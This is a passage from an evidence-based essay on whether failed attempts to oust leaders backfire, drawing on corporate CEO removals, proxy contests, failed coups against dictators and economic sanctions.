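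The example doesn't prove that backfires are rare. If people remembered every outcome equally well, nine backfires among twenty remembered cases would suggest that 45 per cent of attempts backfire. Nobody knows the real rates, so the best check is to count attempts from a list compiled without regard to how they ended.

Steve Jobs's departure from Apple shows how a comeback can affect how people remember a removal. When the computer maker HP parted with its chief executive, Mark Hurd, in 2010, Larry Ellison, the head of the software company Oracle, called it the worst personnel decision since Apple's board fired Jobs, Channel Insider reported. Jobs had left Apple in 1985, so Ellison passed over 25 years of other dismissals and chose one that was followed by a famous comeback.

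Apple's removal of Jobs held for twelve years. He lost a power struggle with the chief executive, John Sculley, and left to found another computer company, NeXT. He returned to lead Apple in 1997, after it ran into serious trouble and bought NeXT. Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”* that Apple took him back only after he had learned how to lead. If so, his removal may have made him more powerful in the end, but anyone judging it in 1990 would have called it a success.

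### When shareholders try to replace directors

Shareholder campaigns offer a list of attempts that is closer to complete. In a proxy contest, dissatisfied shareholders nominate their own candidates for a company's board and ask the other shareholders to vote for them. For a preliminary paper, *New Evidence on the Effectiveness of the Proxy Mechanism*, Fleming (1995) searched news archives for public threats of a contest at companies on the New York and American stock exchanges between 1977 and 1988, and found 185.

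Challengers got something in 115 of the 185 campaigns, or 62 per cent. Of these, 78 ended without a vote because the company agreed to a sale, settled with the challengers or restructured. In the other 37, challengers won all or part of what they wanted in a vote. Management won outright in 41 of the 79 campaigns that reached a vote, so a study of the votes alone would find that incumbents win slightly more than half the time.

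That figure is a little high, because in 17 of the settlements the company bought back the challengers' shares, which may just mean it paid them to drop their challenge. Without those cases, the share falls to 53 per cent. In 2014, activists gained board seats in 73 per cent of proxy contests, according to figures in *Directors' Career Concerns*.

Managers who won the vote often didn't keep their jobs for long. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1989), in *Proxy Contests and the Governance of Publicly Held Corporations*, followed 60 contests from 1978 to 1985. Management usually kept a majority of the board, but three years later fewer than a fifth of the companies were still independent, listed and under the same managers. That fits poorly with the idea that failed challenges usually entrench their targets. But companies that attract a contest are often struggling, and some of their managers would have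 left anyway. The companies in Fleming's sample had lagged the market by about 17.5 per cent over the five years before the threat.

Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014), in *Shareholder democracy in play*, separated the effect of facing a vote from the effect of working at a struggling company. Many companies stagger their elections, so only some directors stand each year, on a timetable fixed before any campaign begins. Using all proxy contests from 1996 to 2010, Fos and Tsoutsoura compared directors who were up for election with colleagues on the same board who were not. Those up for election went on to lose 58 per cent more seats on other companies' boards.

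Most of that damage seems to have fallen on the losers. *Career Consequences of Proxy Contests* (Fos 2013), in figures from an earlier draft, reports that directors whom shareholders voted out lost an average of 0.81 seats on other boards. Those who survived the vote lost 0.36, and colleagues who weren't up for election lost 0.44, so surviving a vote doesn't seem to have led to any extra loss of seats. However, seats on other boards measure reputation, and a director could lose them while gaining power at the company that faced the campaign.

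These samples have their own selection effect, which makes them weaker evidence for the view. Shareholders rarely start a contest against a founder who holds a majority of the votes, because they would lose. Challengers mostly pick targets they think they can beat, so their success rate overstates how easily they could remove a leader chosen at random.

### Four removals that held

In March 2005 Boeing's board asked its chief executive, Harry Stonecipher, to resign over a relationship with another Boeing executive. According to Boeing (2005), the chair had received an anonymous tip ten days earlier, and in-house and outside lawyers had investigated it. Stonecipher had little leverage over the board. He was due to retire the following year, and FlightGlobal considered two of Boeing's division heads strong candidates to succeed him.

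Steve Easterbrook was probably harder to replace at McDonald's, because he had led its push into delivery and online ordering. The board investigated his relationship with an employee and voted on a Friday in November 2019 to dismiss him, as BNN Bloomberg's *McDonald's fires CEO Easterbrook over relationship with employee* reported. That Sunday, McDonald's (2019) announced his departure and named the head of its American business as his permanent successor. Easterbrook told employees that he agreed with the board, according to Fortune (2019). He thereby gave up his best chance of rallying staff or investors against the decision.

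Mark Hurd's departure hurt HP, but HP did not reverse his removal. Its shares fell almost 10 per cent in after-hours trading when it announced his resignation, Datamation reported. An inquiry had found that he broke the company's rules of business conduct but not its sexual harassment policy, according to HP (2010). Ellison claimed that the directors had split six to four over whether to publicise the harassment claim. HP replied that they had voted only once, unanimously, for his resignation. A month later Hurd joined Oracle as co-president, according to eWeek's *Oracle Hires Former HP CEO Mark Hurd as President*.

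By January 2011 four of HP's directors were also due to leave. Fortune (2011) noted that three directors had left Morgan Stanley's board after a similar change of chief executive, and that all nine had left Tyco's. Directors can therefore lose their seats even when the ousted chief executive stays out, so the departure of the directors who dismissed Altman is weaker evidence than it looks that the dismissal backfired.

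Travis Kalanick was in the strongest position of the four. He had co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber, was its largest shareholder and controlled three board seats. He and his allies had enough votes to refuse to resign. In June 2017 two investors brought a letter demanding his resignation to his hotel in Chicago, and he agreed to resign that day. The investors acted for five investment firms with about 40 per cent of the votes and 28 per cent of the stock, according to Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019).

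Kalanick had the formal authority to stay but had lost the support that made staying worthwhile. Deccan Herald reports that executives, directors, investors and even close friends had deserted him over months of scandal. When he phoned Arianna Huffington, a fellow director, for advice, she told him the investors' suggestions were worth considering. Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* reported that more than 1,100 employees, nearly 10 per cent of the staff, afterwards asked the board to bring him back. They didn't threaten to leave in their letter.

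Uber's investors needed months more to secure the result, because Kalanick kept his board seat. In August one of the five firms, Benchmark, sued him for fraud. In a letter to Uber's employees, Benchmark accused him of refusing to sign board changes he had agreed to, and suggested that someone was manipulating the search for a successor so that he could return (Marinova, 2017, *Read Benchmark’s Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It’s Suing Former CEO*). Kalanick's spokesperson said the suit was full of lies.

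In early October two of Travis Kalanick's nominees joined Uber's board (Fortune, *Uber's Board of Directors Just Added Two Allies of Former CEO Travis*, 2017). A day later the directors voted to abolish the shares with extra votes and to enlarge the board from 11 seats to 17 (Fortune, *Uber's Board Approves Huge Investment While Reducing Founder Kalanick's Influence*, 2017). Kalanick could still return as chief executive, but only if a majority of the independent directors supported him (Axios, *Uber board splits difference with Travis Kalanick*, 2017).

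### How much credit does preparation deserve?

People who think success depends on execution usually recommend the same preparations. Challengers should secure allies before they act, so that the leader has fewer people to win back. They should be ready to explain their reasons, because staff and investors who hear no explanation will come up with their own. And they should have a successor in place, so that work continues and employees have somebody else to follow.

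| Removal | Support at the time | Reasons ready | Permanent successor ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2005 | Board | Completed inquiry | No |
| HP, 2010 | Board | Completed inquiry | No |
| Uber, 2017 | Five large investors | Months of public scandal and an outside law firm's report | No |
| McDonald's, 2019 | Board | Completed inquiry | Yes |

Only McDonald's had a permanent successor ready. Boeing and HP each put the finance chief in charge, and Uber relied on a committee of executives. A challenger therefore seems to need someone who can take over immediately, but not necessarily a permanent successor.

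The evidence for having reasons ready is more consistent. In all four removals, the challengers could point to findings or events that supported their case. But OpenAI's board explained its decision only vaguely, and Nvidia's directors took Huang back before their investigators had finished. Tian and colleagues argue that the kind of reason matters more, and that removals over misconduct or dishonesty usually last. However, the boards of OpenAI and Nvidia both accused their chief executives of a lack of candour, and both men returned.

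Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether poor preparation causes these attempts to fail. Suppose a careful board would make ten preparations, and boards on average neglect three of them whether or not they succeed. Critics look for mistakes after a failure and find those three, but few people look after a success. FlightGlobal did question Boeing's succession planning in 2005, but the chief executive's removal held, so nobody now cites the planning as a blunder.

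Kalanick had the votes to refuse when Uber's investors sent a letter demanding his resignation. If he had refused, the investors would have looked reckless. They had no successor lined up, only one director had signed the letter, and their plan left Kalanick with a seat on the board. Commentators would have blamed the failure on these weaknesses, though the investors' preparations would have been the same as in the attempt that succeeded.

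The advice to secure allies first can also become circular. If employees abandon a board, a critic can always say that the board should have won them over beforehand, even if nothing would have persuaded them. In a fair test, people would rate the preparations without knowing the outcome, and the leaders compared would be equally hard to replace. Stonecipher might have left without a fight even if Boeing's board had handled his dismissal badly.

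### China's action against Jack Ma

China's campaign against Jack Ma suggests that a strong enough challenger can succeed without much preparation. Ma founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group. In October 2020 he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share listing, which was due in two days and would have been the largest share sale in history.

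The securities regulator had approved Ant's share sale only two weeks before it was halted, and Ant had to refund investors who had already paid. The reversal was disorderly, but the constraint held. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In January 2023 Ant announced a restructuring that cut Ma's share of its votes from more than 50 per cent to about 6 per cent.

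Ma had almost nothing to threaten the state with. His companies needed its permission to operate, and his investors could sell their shares but couldn't overrule a regulator. They did sell, and Alibaba lost well over half its market value within two years, though not only because of the crackdown. The government could withstand that loss. In February 2025 Ma attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and business leaders, a sign that he was back in favour, but he had not regained control of Ant. A company's board is in a much weaker position than the state because it depends on employees and investors who may side with the leader.

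## Do rulers gain power by surviving a coup attempt?

Companies seldom disclose that a board tried and failed to dismiss its chief executive, so nobody can say how such failures usually affect a chief executive's power. Failed coups are much easier to study because they are hard to hide, there have been hundreds since the Second World War, and political scientists have scored dictators' personal power year by year.

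Powell and Thyne, who maintain one of the main lists of coups, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. About half of all coups fail.

### Personal power before and after a failed coup

The most direct evidence comes from *The Rush To Personalize*, in which Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They measured personalisation with eight indicators, such as whether the ruler promotes officers for loyalty and controls appointments to high office. A statistical model treats each indicator as an imperfect sign of one underlying trait and combines them into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most personal rule. The two coup lists they used include 139 and 176 failed coups in these regimes.

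On average, a dictator's score rises by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survives one. But dictators who face coups may differ from those who don't, so Timoneda and colleagues also compared each ruler's scores in the three years before a failed coup with his scores in the three years after it. The typical score fell from 0.385 three years before the coup to about 0.36 one year before. It then rose from 0.366 at the time of the coup to 0.497 two years later, and levelled off in the third year. By comparison, Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the 2000s.

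Scores were flat before the coup, which suggests that these rulers were not, on average, already gathering power. Timoneda and colleagues also found no significant increase in scores in the one, two or three years before a failed coup.

However, the personalisation scores are annual, so they can't show the order of events within a year. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council on 10 December 1967, and the leader of their faction launched a coup four days later. It failed, and Boumédiène's score rose from 0.427 to 0.59. Some of that rise may have come from the power grab that provoked the coup.

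A flat path also doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had attempted a coup. To estimate this, Timoneda and colleagues took 23 rulers who had survived a failed coup, with no successful coup in the three years before or after. They compared these rulers' average score with a weighted average for 39 others who had faced a successful coup but never a failed one. Chance has a lot to do with whether a coup succeeds, so the two groups were probably about equally exposed to coups. An algorithm chose the weights so that the two averages moved similarly before the failed coups. A year after those coups, the survivors' average was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's.

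This is the best estimate of how much power a ruler gains from a failed coup, but it may be too high. Rulers who fell to a coup may have fallen because they had gathered little personal power, so comparing survivors with them could overstate the gain. Rulers who gained nothing from surviving one coup were also perhaps more likely to fall to the next. If so, the estimate omits some of the survivors who gained least, because it excludes everyone who fell within three years.

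The effect also fades. When Timoneda and colleagues extended the analysis to rulers' whole time in office, it was smaller and, once they controlled for other influences, at best weakly significant. In their yearly data it was about 0.05, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 in the short term. Other dictators may partly catch up, since most gain power over time. There is therefore good evidence that rulers' personal power surges after they survive a coup attempt, but weaker evidence that the gain lasts.

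### Libya and Sierra Leone

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 with a group of young officers and at first ruled as chairman of a twelve-member council. He stepped down as prime minister in 1972 and gave up his remaining administrative duties in 1974, and his power seemed to be waning. In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He also began to fill sensitive army and security posts with members of his tribe. His personalisation score rose by 62 per cent.

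Since Gaddafi had been giving up posts before 1975, it's hard to argue that he would have gained this power anyway. But an air force unit still rebelled in August 1980, and he needed the help of East German military advisers to crush it. Another coup failed in 1993. After each attempt he relied more heavily on armed units that answered to him personally, and he stayed in power until 2011.

A failed coup in Sierra Leone strengthened the country's ruler, Siaka Stevens, even though it had exposed his weakness. In March 1971 rebel soldiers attacked his residence, and he went into hiding. The coup collapsed only after the army's third-in-command denounced it in a broadcast and other senior officers turned against the coup's leader. Within about a month, Stevens had brought in troops from Guinea, proposed a new paramilitary force and obtained a constitution that made him executive president. His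 score rose from 0.251 to 0.585.

Stevens used the weeks after the coup attempt to build defences that he had lacked. If the attempt had only revealed power that he already held, it should have encouraged his opponents, because it nearly succeeded. He would probably have gained some power without it, since he had started to purge officers and had banned an opposition party in 1970. But the foreign troops and the paramilitary force look like responses to the attempt.

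### Why surviving an assassin does not have the same effect

A failed coup might strengthen a ruler simply by providing an excuse for repression. A failed assassination also provides one, so Timoneda and colleagues repeated their analysis with assassination attempts that were not part of a coup. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* reports that rulers' scores on average fell sharply after a failed assassination and then rose slowly. After a civil war broke out, scores fell slightly and then recovered.

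Assassins usually act alone or in small groups, and many come from outside the regime, so a failed assassination exposes few of the ruler's rivals. Assassins also threaten the ruler's colleagues less than coup plotters do. A successful coup would bring in another faction, which could replace ministers and generals who had stayed loyal. After a failed coup, these insiders may therefore accept a stronger ruler to protect themselves. They have less reason to do so after someone tries to kill the ruler without trying to take over the government.

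The assassination test suggests that an excuse is not enough, although in Turkey after 2016 the excuse seemed to matter more than the exposure of rivals. The test can't distinguish a real gain in power from the revelation of power the ruler already held, because a failed assassination doesn't show how many officers would have defended the ruler. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why scores fell sharply rather than merely failing to rise.

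### Do failed coups push rulers to reform?

In *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, Thyne and Powell (2016) argue that a failed coup can make a ruler give up some power. He learns that some people inside his own regime want him gone and that others may try again, so he may decide that an election he could lose is safer than waiting for the next coup. In their data on authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that a country became democratic, although the chance remained low.

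Powell later helped to challenge this result. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) re-examined the cases behind it, looking closely at those in Africa. The source data rate countries from −10 to +10 and date a transition to the year when the rating reaches +6. By then the transition is nearly over, and it may have begun years before. A coup that fails between the start of the transition and that year can appear to have caused a change that was already under way.

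Mali is the clearest case. In March 1991, after the regime had killed around 300 protesters, officers under Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew the dictator, Moussa Traoré, and began a transition to civilian rule. That July the interior minister, Lamine Diabira, tried to seize power. Touré said the plotters acted because they opposed handing power to an elected civilian government. They failed, and an elected president took office in June 1992. Because the data show a failed coup in 1991 and a transition in 1992, the statistical analysis counts Mali as evidence that failed coups promote democracy, even though this plot was against the transition.

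The result is based on only 13 transitions worldwide, and in 11 of them a ruler lost power in some other way at around the same time.

| What else happened around the failed coup | Transitions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| A successful coup | 6 | Argentina, Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti, Mali, Portugal |
| The ruler fell in another way | 5 | Dominican Republic, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Venezuela |
| Neither | 2 | Madagascar, Zambia |

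In the Philippines, for example, the plotters of July 1986 were trying to overthrow Corazon Aquino, who had already succeeded the fallen dictator, Ferdinand Marcos. In Madagascar, the government had scheduled elections before the failed coup of July 1992, and the attackers were apparently followers of a radical preacher, not regime insiders.

Thyne and Powell's argument fits Zambia best. By late June 1990, protests over food prices had led President Kenneth Kaunda to promise a referendum on one-party rule. On 30 June, crowds in the capital celebrated a coup attempt before it collapsed. Kaunda then skipped the referendum and allowed a multiparty election, which he lost. Powell and colleagues accept that the coup attempt may have changed his policy, but point out that the protests had already won concessions. *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup* (Dahl and Gleditsch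 2023) also stresses the role of protest.

A separate statistical check supports the criticism. Timoneda and colleagues cite a replication of Thyne and Powell's analysis by Chin, one of their co-authors. It found that some types of successful coup made democracy more likely but that failed coups did not.

Failed coups seldom lead to a change of regime. Among failed coups against dictatorships since 1950, about 6 per cent preceded a transition to democracy and 3 per cent preceded a new dictatorship. In the other 91 per cent, the same regime carried on. Studies that measure only regime change can't show whether rulers in those cases grew stronger, so their findings are compatible with the surge in personal power that Timoneda and colleagues measured.

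### Further along the same path

Powell and colleagues still think failed coups matter. They argue that a failed coup exposes a leader's opponents and gives the leader an excuse to remove them, which helps democrats as well as autocrats. A failed coup therefore tends to push a country further in the direction it was already moving.

In September 2015, part of Burkina Faso's presidential guard tried to overthrow a transitional government that was preparing for elections. The coup collapsed within about a week. Parliament quickly dissolved the guard, and the country held its elections that November. In this case, the power the government gained by surviving the coup helped it complete a transition to democracy.

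A failed coup helped Kenya's autocratic president, Daniel arap Moi, gain more power. Moi had made the country a one-party state by law in June 1982, and junior members of the air force tried to overthrow him that August. He then detained opposition leaders and replaced the heads of the air force and police. His government took away parliament's right to obtain information from the president's office. In 1983 he forced out a powerful minister, Charles Njonjo, and called an early election in which many of Njonjo's allies lost their seats.

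It is hard to tell from cases like Kenya whether the failed coup made a difference, because the country was already becoming more authoritarian. Powell and colleagues argue, plausibly, that Moi could not have consolidated power so quickly without the coup attempt, but they can't observe how Kenya would have changed without it.

Their argument also doesn't fit well with the average pattern that Timoneda and colleagues found, in which personalisation was flat or falling before the coup attempt and rose only afterwards. That average may combine rulers like Gaddafi in Libya, who changed direction after the attempt, with rulers like Moi, who were already gathering power.

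### When chance decides who survives

Coups don't fail at random, which weakens comparisons of rulers before and after failed coups. A ruler with loyal officers is more likely to survive a coup attempt and can also gather power more easily afterwards. The officers' loyalty may therefore explain both the ruler's survival and the later gain in power.

Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, largely avoid this problem by studying assassination attempts, where the leader's survival often depends on small accidents. In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. Leaders who attract assassins may differ from other leaders, but those who are killed should on average resemble those who survive, so any later difference between their countries is probably due to whether the leader died.

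Jones and Olken collected data on 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt.

That is strong evidence that removing an autocrat can matter, but it doesn't show that autocrats gain power by surviving. Suppose that 10 per cent of these countries would have become democratic if nobody had attacked their rulers. A 13-point gap could then mean that 23 per cent became democratic after a killing and 10 per cent after a failed attempt, in which case survival made no difference to the chance of democracy. It could also mean 18 per cent after a killing and 5 per cent after a failed attempt, in which case survival made democracy less likely.

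To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare autocrats who survived an attack with autocrats who were not attacked. These groups may differ in other ways, because chance does not decide who is attacked. The drop in personalisation after failed assassinations gives some reason to doubt that survival alone strengthens a ruler, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the 13-point gap.

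### Organisations without armies or prisons

Rulers who survived a coup attempt made their clearest gains in control over the armed forces. The strongest single change was that they promoted more officers for loyalty. The increase in control over the security forces remained significant even when Timoneda and colleagues left purges out of the measure. This limits what companies can learn from coups, because chief executives can't create an armed guard or jail the directors who voted to dismiss them.

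Two of the civilian indicators have closer equivalents in companies. After a failed coup, the chance that a ruler personally controlled appointments to high office rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. A chief executive who survives a challenge could similarly gain control over senior management appointments. But rulers did not gain control over appointments to the ruling party's executive committee, perhaps the closest equivalent of a board of directors.

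A failed dismissal also gives a chief executive a weaker case for a purge than a failed coup gives a ruler, because directors who vote to dismiss a chief executive are using a power the company's rules give them, while people who launch a coup have broken the law. Directors who lose their seats can work elsewhere, so the next directors have less to fear than the next group of military officers. Fear of a rival faction is the mechanism most likely to carry over from coups to companies. Senior managers who expect the challengers to replace them have reason to support the chief executive, even if they would have preferred a weaker one.

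To find out whether failed attempts to dismiss a chief executive backfire, researchers would need a list of attempts that includes unannounced ones, which probably means access to board minutes. For each company, they would count the directors and senior managers who owed their posts to the chief executive, each year for several years before and after the attempt. They would also need similar companies where nobody made an attempt, for some reason other than the chief executive's strength.

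Staggered board elections, which Fos and Tsoutsoura used to study directors' careers, could provide that reason. Researchers could compare chief executives whose seats were up for election during a shareholder campaign with those whose seats were not, and track both groups' control over appointments for five years. They would have to include the chief executives who lost, because those who won would be unusually strong to begin with.

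## Do sanctions strengthen the rulers and firms they target?

Unlike coup plotters, who act from inside a regime to remove the ruler, governments that impose sanctions act from outside and usually want only a change of policy. They restrict trade, lending or travel to put pressure on the other country. People who suffer as a result may blame their own ruler or the foreign governments.

Sanctions often fail. *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (Peksen 2022) puts their success rate at about 30 per cent. *Sanctions and Public Opinion* (Seitz and Zazzaro 2019) cites a count of 40 successes in 115 episodes since 1914, but the political scientist Robert Pape reduced the number of successes to 5. Sanctions that fail to change a policy may still weaken the ruler.

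Sanctions could strengthen a ruler if people rally to him because foreigners have attacked the country. They could also strengthen him if shortages make people and firms depend more on whoever controls the supply.

### Sanctions or Crimea?

In late February 2014 Russian forces seized Crimea from Ukraine. The United States announced sanctions on 6 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula later that month. President Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose from 65 per cent in February to 80 per cent in April (Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi, *To Russia with Love?*, 2024). The sanctions and the annexation came so close together that the ratings can't show which one Russians were reacting to.

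Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally Around the Flag?*, tested whether reminding Russians about sanctions changed their support for the country's leadership. In two national surveys of about 2,000 and 1,600 people, everyone rated the leadership from 1 to 5, but a randomly chosen part of the sample heard the reminder first.

| Reminder before the question | Average rating, November 2016 | Average rating, January 2017 |
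|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| US sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| EU sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| US sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

The reminders about sanctions alone made no statistically significant difference. Adding a mention of Crimea raised the rating by 0.24 points over the reminder about US sanctions, and by 0.36 over no reminder. Frye concludes that Russians rallied because of the annexation, which was very popular, not the sanctions. Rulers often incur sanctions by doing things that please their own public, so their popularity can rise when sanctions are imposed without the sanctions causing it.

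Some groups differed from the average. In a later summary, *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2024), Frye reports that people who already distrusted Putin, or who had recently had money troubles, became less supportive of the government when reminded of sanctions. A reminder of the weak economy reduced support in most groups.

However, everyone in these surveys had lived under sanctions for more than two years, including the people who heard no reminder. If the sanctions had made Russians rally behind Putin in 2014 and the effect had lasted, a reminder in 2016 might have added nothing. The experiments are good evidence that drawing attention to sanctions didn't increase support, but they can't show how popular Putin would have been without sanctions.

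### How Russians voted where sanctions hit harder

Gold and colleagues used election results to make the missing comparison. They used a model of international trade to estimate how much each Russian region would have exported without sanctions, allowing for other changes such as commodity prices. They defined a region's exposure to sanctions as its shortfall in exports divided by that estimate. A region that exported 80 against an estimate of 100 has an exposure of 0.2.

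Gold and colleagues then compared how votes changed between 2007 and 2018 in places with larger and smaller trade losses. In the average district, exposure to sanctions raised the vote share of Putin and his party by 13 per cent. Most of the gain came from Communist parties, while the liberal opposition's share hardly changed. The main Communist party campaigns on nationalist themes, so the researchers think nationalist voters moved to Putin.

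This result suggests a rally that Frye's surveys could have missed. If pride in the annexation of Crimea was equally strong everywhere, it can't explain the differences between districts. But the regions that lost the most trade may also have had more voters whom the annexation impressed. Gold and colleagues found no sign that voting in the exposed districts was already trending differently before 2014. That check can't rule out that these districts reacted differently to the annexation, which happened at the same time as the sanctions.

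*Did Sanctions Help Putin?* (Peeva, 2019) estimates that having a sanctioned firm nearby raised Putin's share of the vote by 1.54 percentage points between the presidential elections of 2012 and 2018. Peeva located 361 firms on the American and European sanctions lists and matched almost 80,000 polling stations across the two elections. Putin's share rose by 18.2 points at stations within 10 kilometres of a sanctioned firm and by 10.4 points elsewhere, but most of that gap has little to do with sanctions. The stations near sanctioned firms were nearly all in cities, where Putin had done worse in 2012 and had more room to recover.

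Even that gain appeared only near firms that added staff between 2013 and 2017. Near firms that cut staff, the estimated effect was negative, though not statistically significant. Peeva's findings suggest that voters rally when sanctions don't threaten their jobs. Gold and colleagues found more support for Putin in places with larger economic losses, so the two studies' findings conflict on whether hardship helps or hurts a ruler.

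### Gas prices in Ukraine

Seitz and Zazzaro found that Ukrainians who bore more of the cost of a Russian gas cut-off moved further towards their government's position. Russia cut off the gas on 1 January 2006 in a dispute over prices, and Ukrainian gas prices more than doubled that month. Russia didn't call the cut-off a sanction, but it had political aims. Households connected to central gas or heating systems usually couldn't use less or switch fuels, while those that burned wood or coal had more choice.

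The same 4,897 people answered questions about their preferred political and economic systems in 2004 and 2007. Ukraine's government favoured closer ties with the West. Among people who did not hold pro-Western political views in 2004, 21 per cent of those with central gas held them in 2007, compared with 8.5 per cent of those without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Seitz and Zazzaro estimate that exposure through central gas made people 13.3 percentage points more likely to hold such views, and exposure through central heating made them 7.6 points more likely.

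The result depends heavily on the adjustment. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the effect is reversed, and pro-Western political views grew 4.6 points less among people with central heating. Seitz and Zazzaro explain that those people were more pro-Western to begin with, so fewer of them could switch. Their estimates were similar when they dropped everyone who was pro-Western in 2004, but that test misses people who gave up pro-Western views. The Orange Revolution, in which mass protests overturned a flawed presidential election, also happened between the two surveys and may have affected city dwellers more.

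The surveys also can't show whether the government became more popular. Half of the respondents in 2004 gave no usable answer when asked which party they would vote for, so Seitz and Zazzaro instead measured agreement with the government's general outlook. Agreement with a government's outlook can differ widely from support for the government. President Viktor Yushchenko, who led Ukraine during the gas dispute, won only about 5 per cent of the vote when he stood again in 2010.

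### Pride and the army in Iran

The largest changes in opinion come from Iran. *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity* (Farzanegan and Gholipour, 2026) compares a survey of 2,667 Iranians in 2005, before the heaviest sanctions, with one of 1,499 in 2020, during the American "maximum pressure" campaign.

| Answer | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Very proud to be Iranian | 62.8% | 83.5% |
| Strong defence is the country's most important aim | 12.6% | 35.4% |
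| A great deal of confidence in the armed forces | 21.4% | 70.2% |
| A great deal of confidence in the government | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| A great deal of confidence in parliament | 12.5% | 19.9% |

After controlling for age, income, religion and other characteristics, the increases in the first three rows were about 18, 21 and 47 percentage points. But Farzanegan and Gholipour use the survey year to represent sanctions, so their estimate includes the effect of everything else that changed in Iran over 15 years. For example, an American strike killed Qasem Soleimani, a leading Iranian general, in January 2020, and the second survey took place that March and April. Some people may also have been afraid to criticise the armed forces to an interviewer.

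Farzanegan and Gholipour acknowledge that they have shown an association, not a cause. Their comparison with Russia gives another reason for caution. The share of Russians very proud of their nationality was 44.2 per cent in both rounds of the same international survey, although Russia came under sanctions between the two.

Even if sanctions did cause the change in Iran, the armed forces gained most from it and the civilian government very little. A ruler who depends on popular generals may find them harder to overrule.

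The findings are partly compatible, because Frye measured the effect of a reminder, while Seitz and Zazzaro measured the effect of a large increase in household bills. The 2014 sanctions on Russia were also narrower than those on Iran, and Frye suggests that this gave the Kremlin less to exploit. There is reasonable evidence that some people move towards their government's position when foreigners hurt them, but much less evidence that sanctions make rulers more popular overall. Leaders who face prosecution or attack at home may win similar sympathy.

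### Do sanctioned rulers last longer?

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, found that sanctioned rulers lose office more often than they otherwise would, which suggests that sanctions don't usually backfire. The data covered many countries over many years. Seitz and Zazzaro report the effect as a 28 per cent increase in the probability of losing power, which would raise a one in ten chance of falling in a given year to nearly 13 per cent.

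Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles: The Effect of Sanctions on Leader Survival*, objects that sanctioned leaders may have been at greater or lesser risk than others before the sanctions began. In a hypothetical group of 200 leaders, 100 are shaky, each with a 20 per cent chance of falling in a year, and 100 are secure, each with a 5 per cent chance. If foreign governments sanction 60 of the shaky leaders and 20 of the secure ones, about 16 per cent of the sanctioned leaders would fall, compared with 10 per cent of the others, even if the sanctions did nothing. Allowing for such differences and using better data on why leaders left office, Licht found a "considerably more modest effect" and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

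Marinov and Licht disagree about how much sanctions shorten a leader's time in office. Neither found that sanctions lengthen it on average, which counts against the idea that sanctions commonly backfire. But the average effect could be near zero even if sanctions help some rulers and harm others.

The political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright argued in 2010 that the effect of sanctions depends on the type of dictatorship. Personalist rulers buy loyalty with favours, which they often fund with foreign aid or trade revenue, and they have weak institutions for raising money at home. Sanctions can therefore leave them unable to pay their supporters. Regimes built on a strong party or a professional army can more easily raise taxes and shift spending. Escribà-Folch and Wright found that personalist rulers were more likely than other dictators to lose power under sanctions. Rulers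 who gain personal power after surviving a coup may therefore become more vulnerable to pressure from abroad.

Sanctioned rulers also tend to become more repressive. Peksen describes the evidence for this as robust, especially in less democratic countries, and explains that rulers may link their domestic opponents to the foreign threat. More arrests aren't enough to show that the sanctions backfired, because they might mean either that a ruler has gained the strength to crush opponents or that he has more of them to fear.

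### How shortages can create dependence

A ruler can lose money to sanctions and still have more to spend as he likes. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, he can spend freely whatever is left after he pays his supporters. Suppose he has 1,000 and pays 50 supporters 10 each, because they could earn almost that much elsewhere. He has 500 left. Sanctions then cut his resources to 800, but they also ruin the private businesses his supporters could have joined. He has 550 left if each supporter will now stay for 5, but only 300 if they still want 10 each.

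Whether the ruler gains therefore depends on how much the sanctions damage his supporters' alternatives compared with his own income. Peksen makes a similar argument in words, that rulers use public money to shield their key supporters from the costs of sanctions, which may make those supporters more dependent on them. Peksen suggests that this could help explain how the governments of Cuba, Iran and North Korea lasted so long.

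Iraq in the 1990s shows how such dependence can reach a whole population. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions on almost all Iraqi trade. Saddam Hussein's government began distributing rations of basic foods, such as flour, rice, sugar and cooking oil. Food prices rose 250-fold in the first five years, according to figures that Seitz and Zazzaro cite, so few wages could have fed a family without rations. Officials also learned from the ration lists where families lived.

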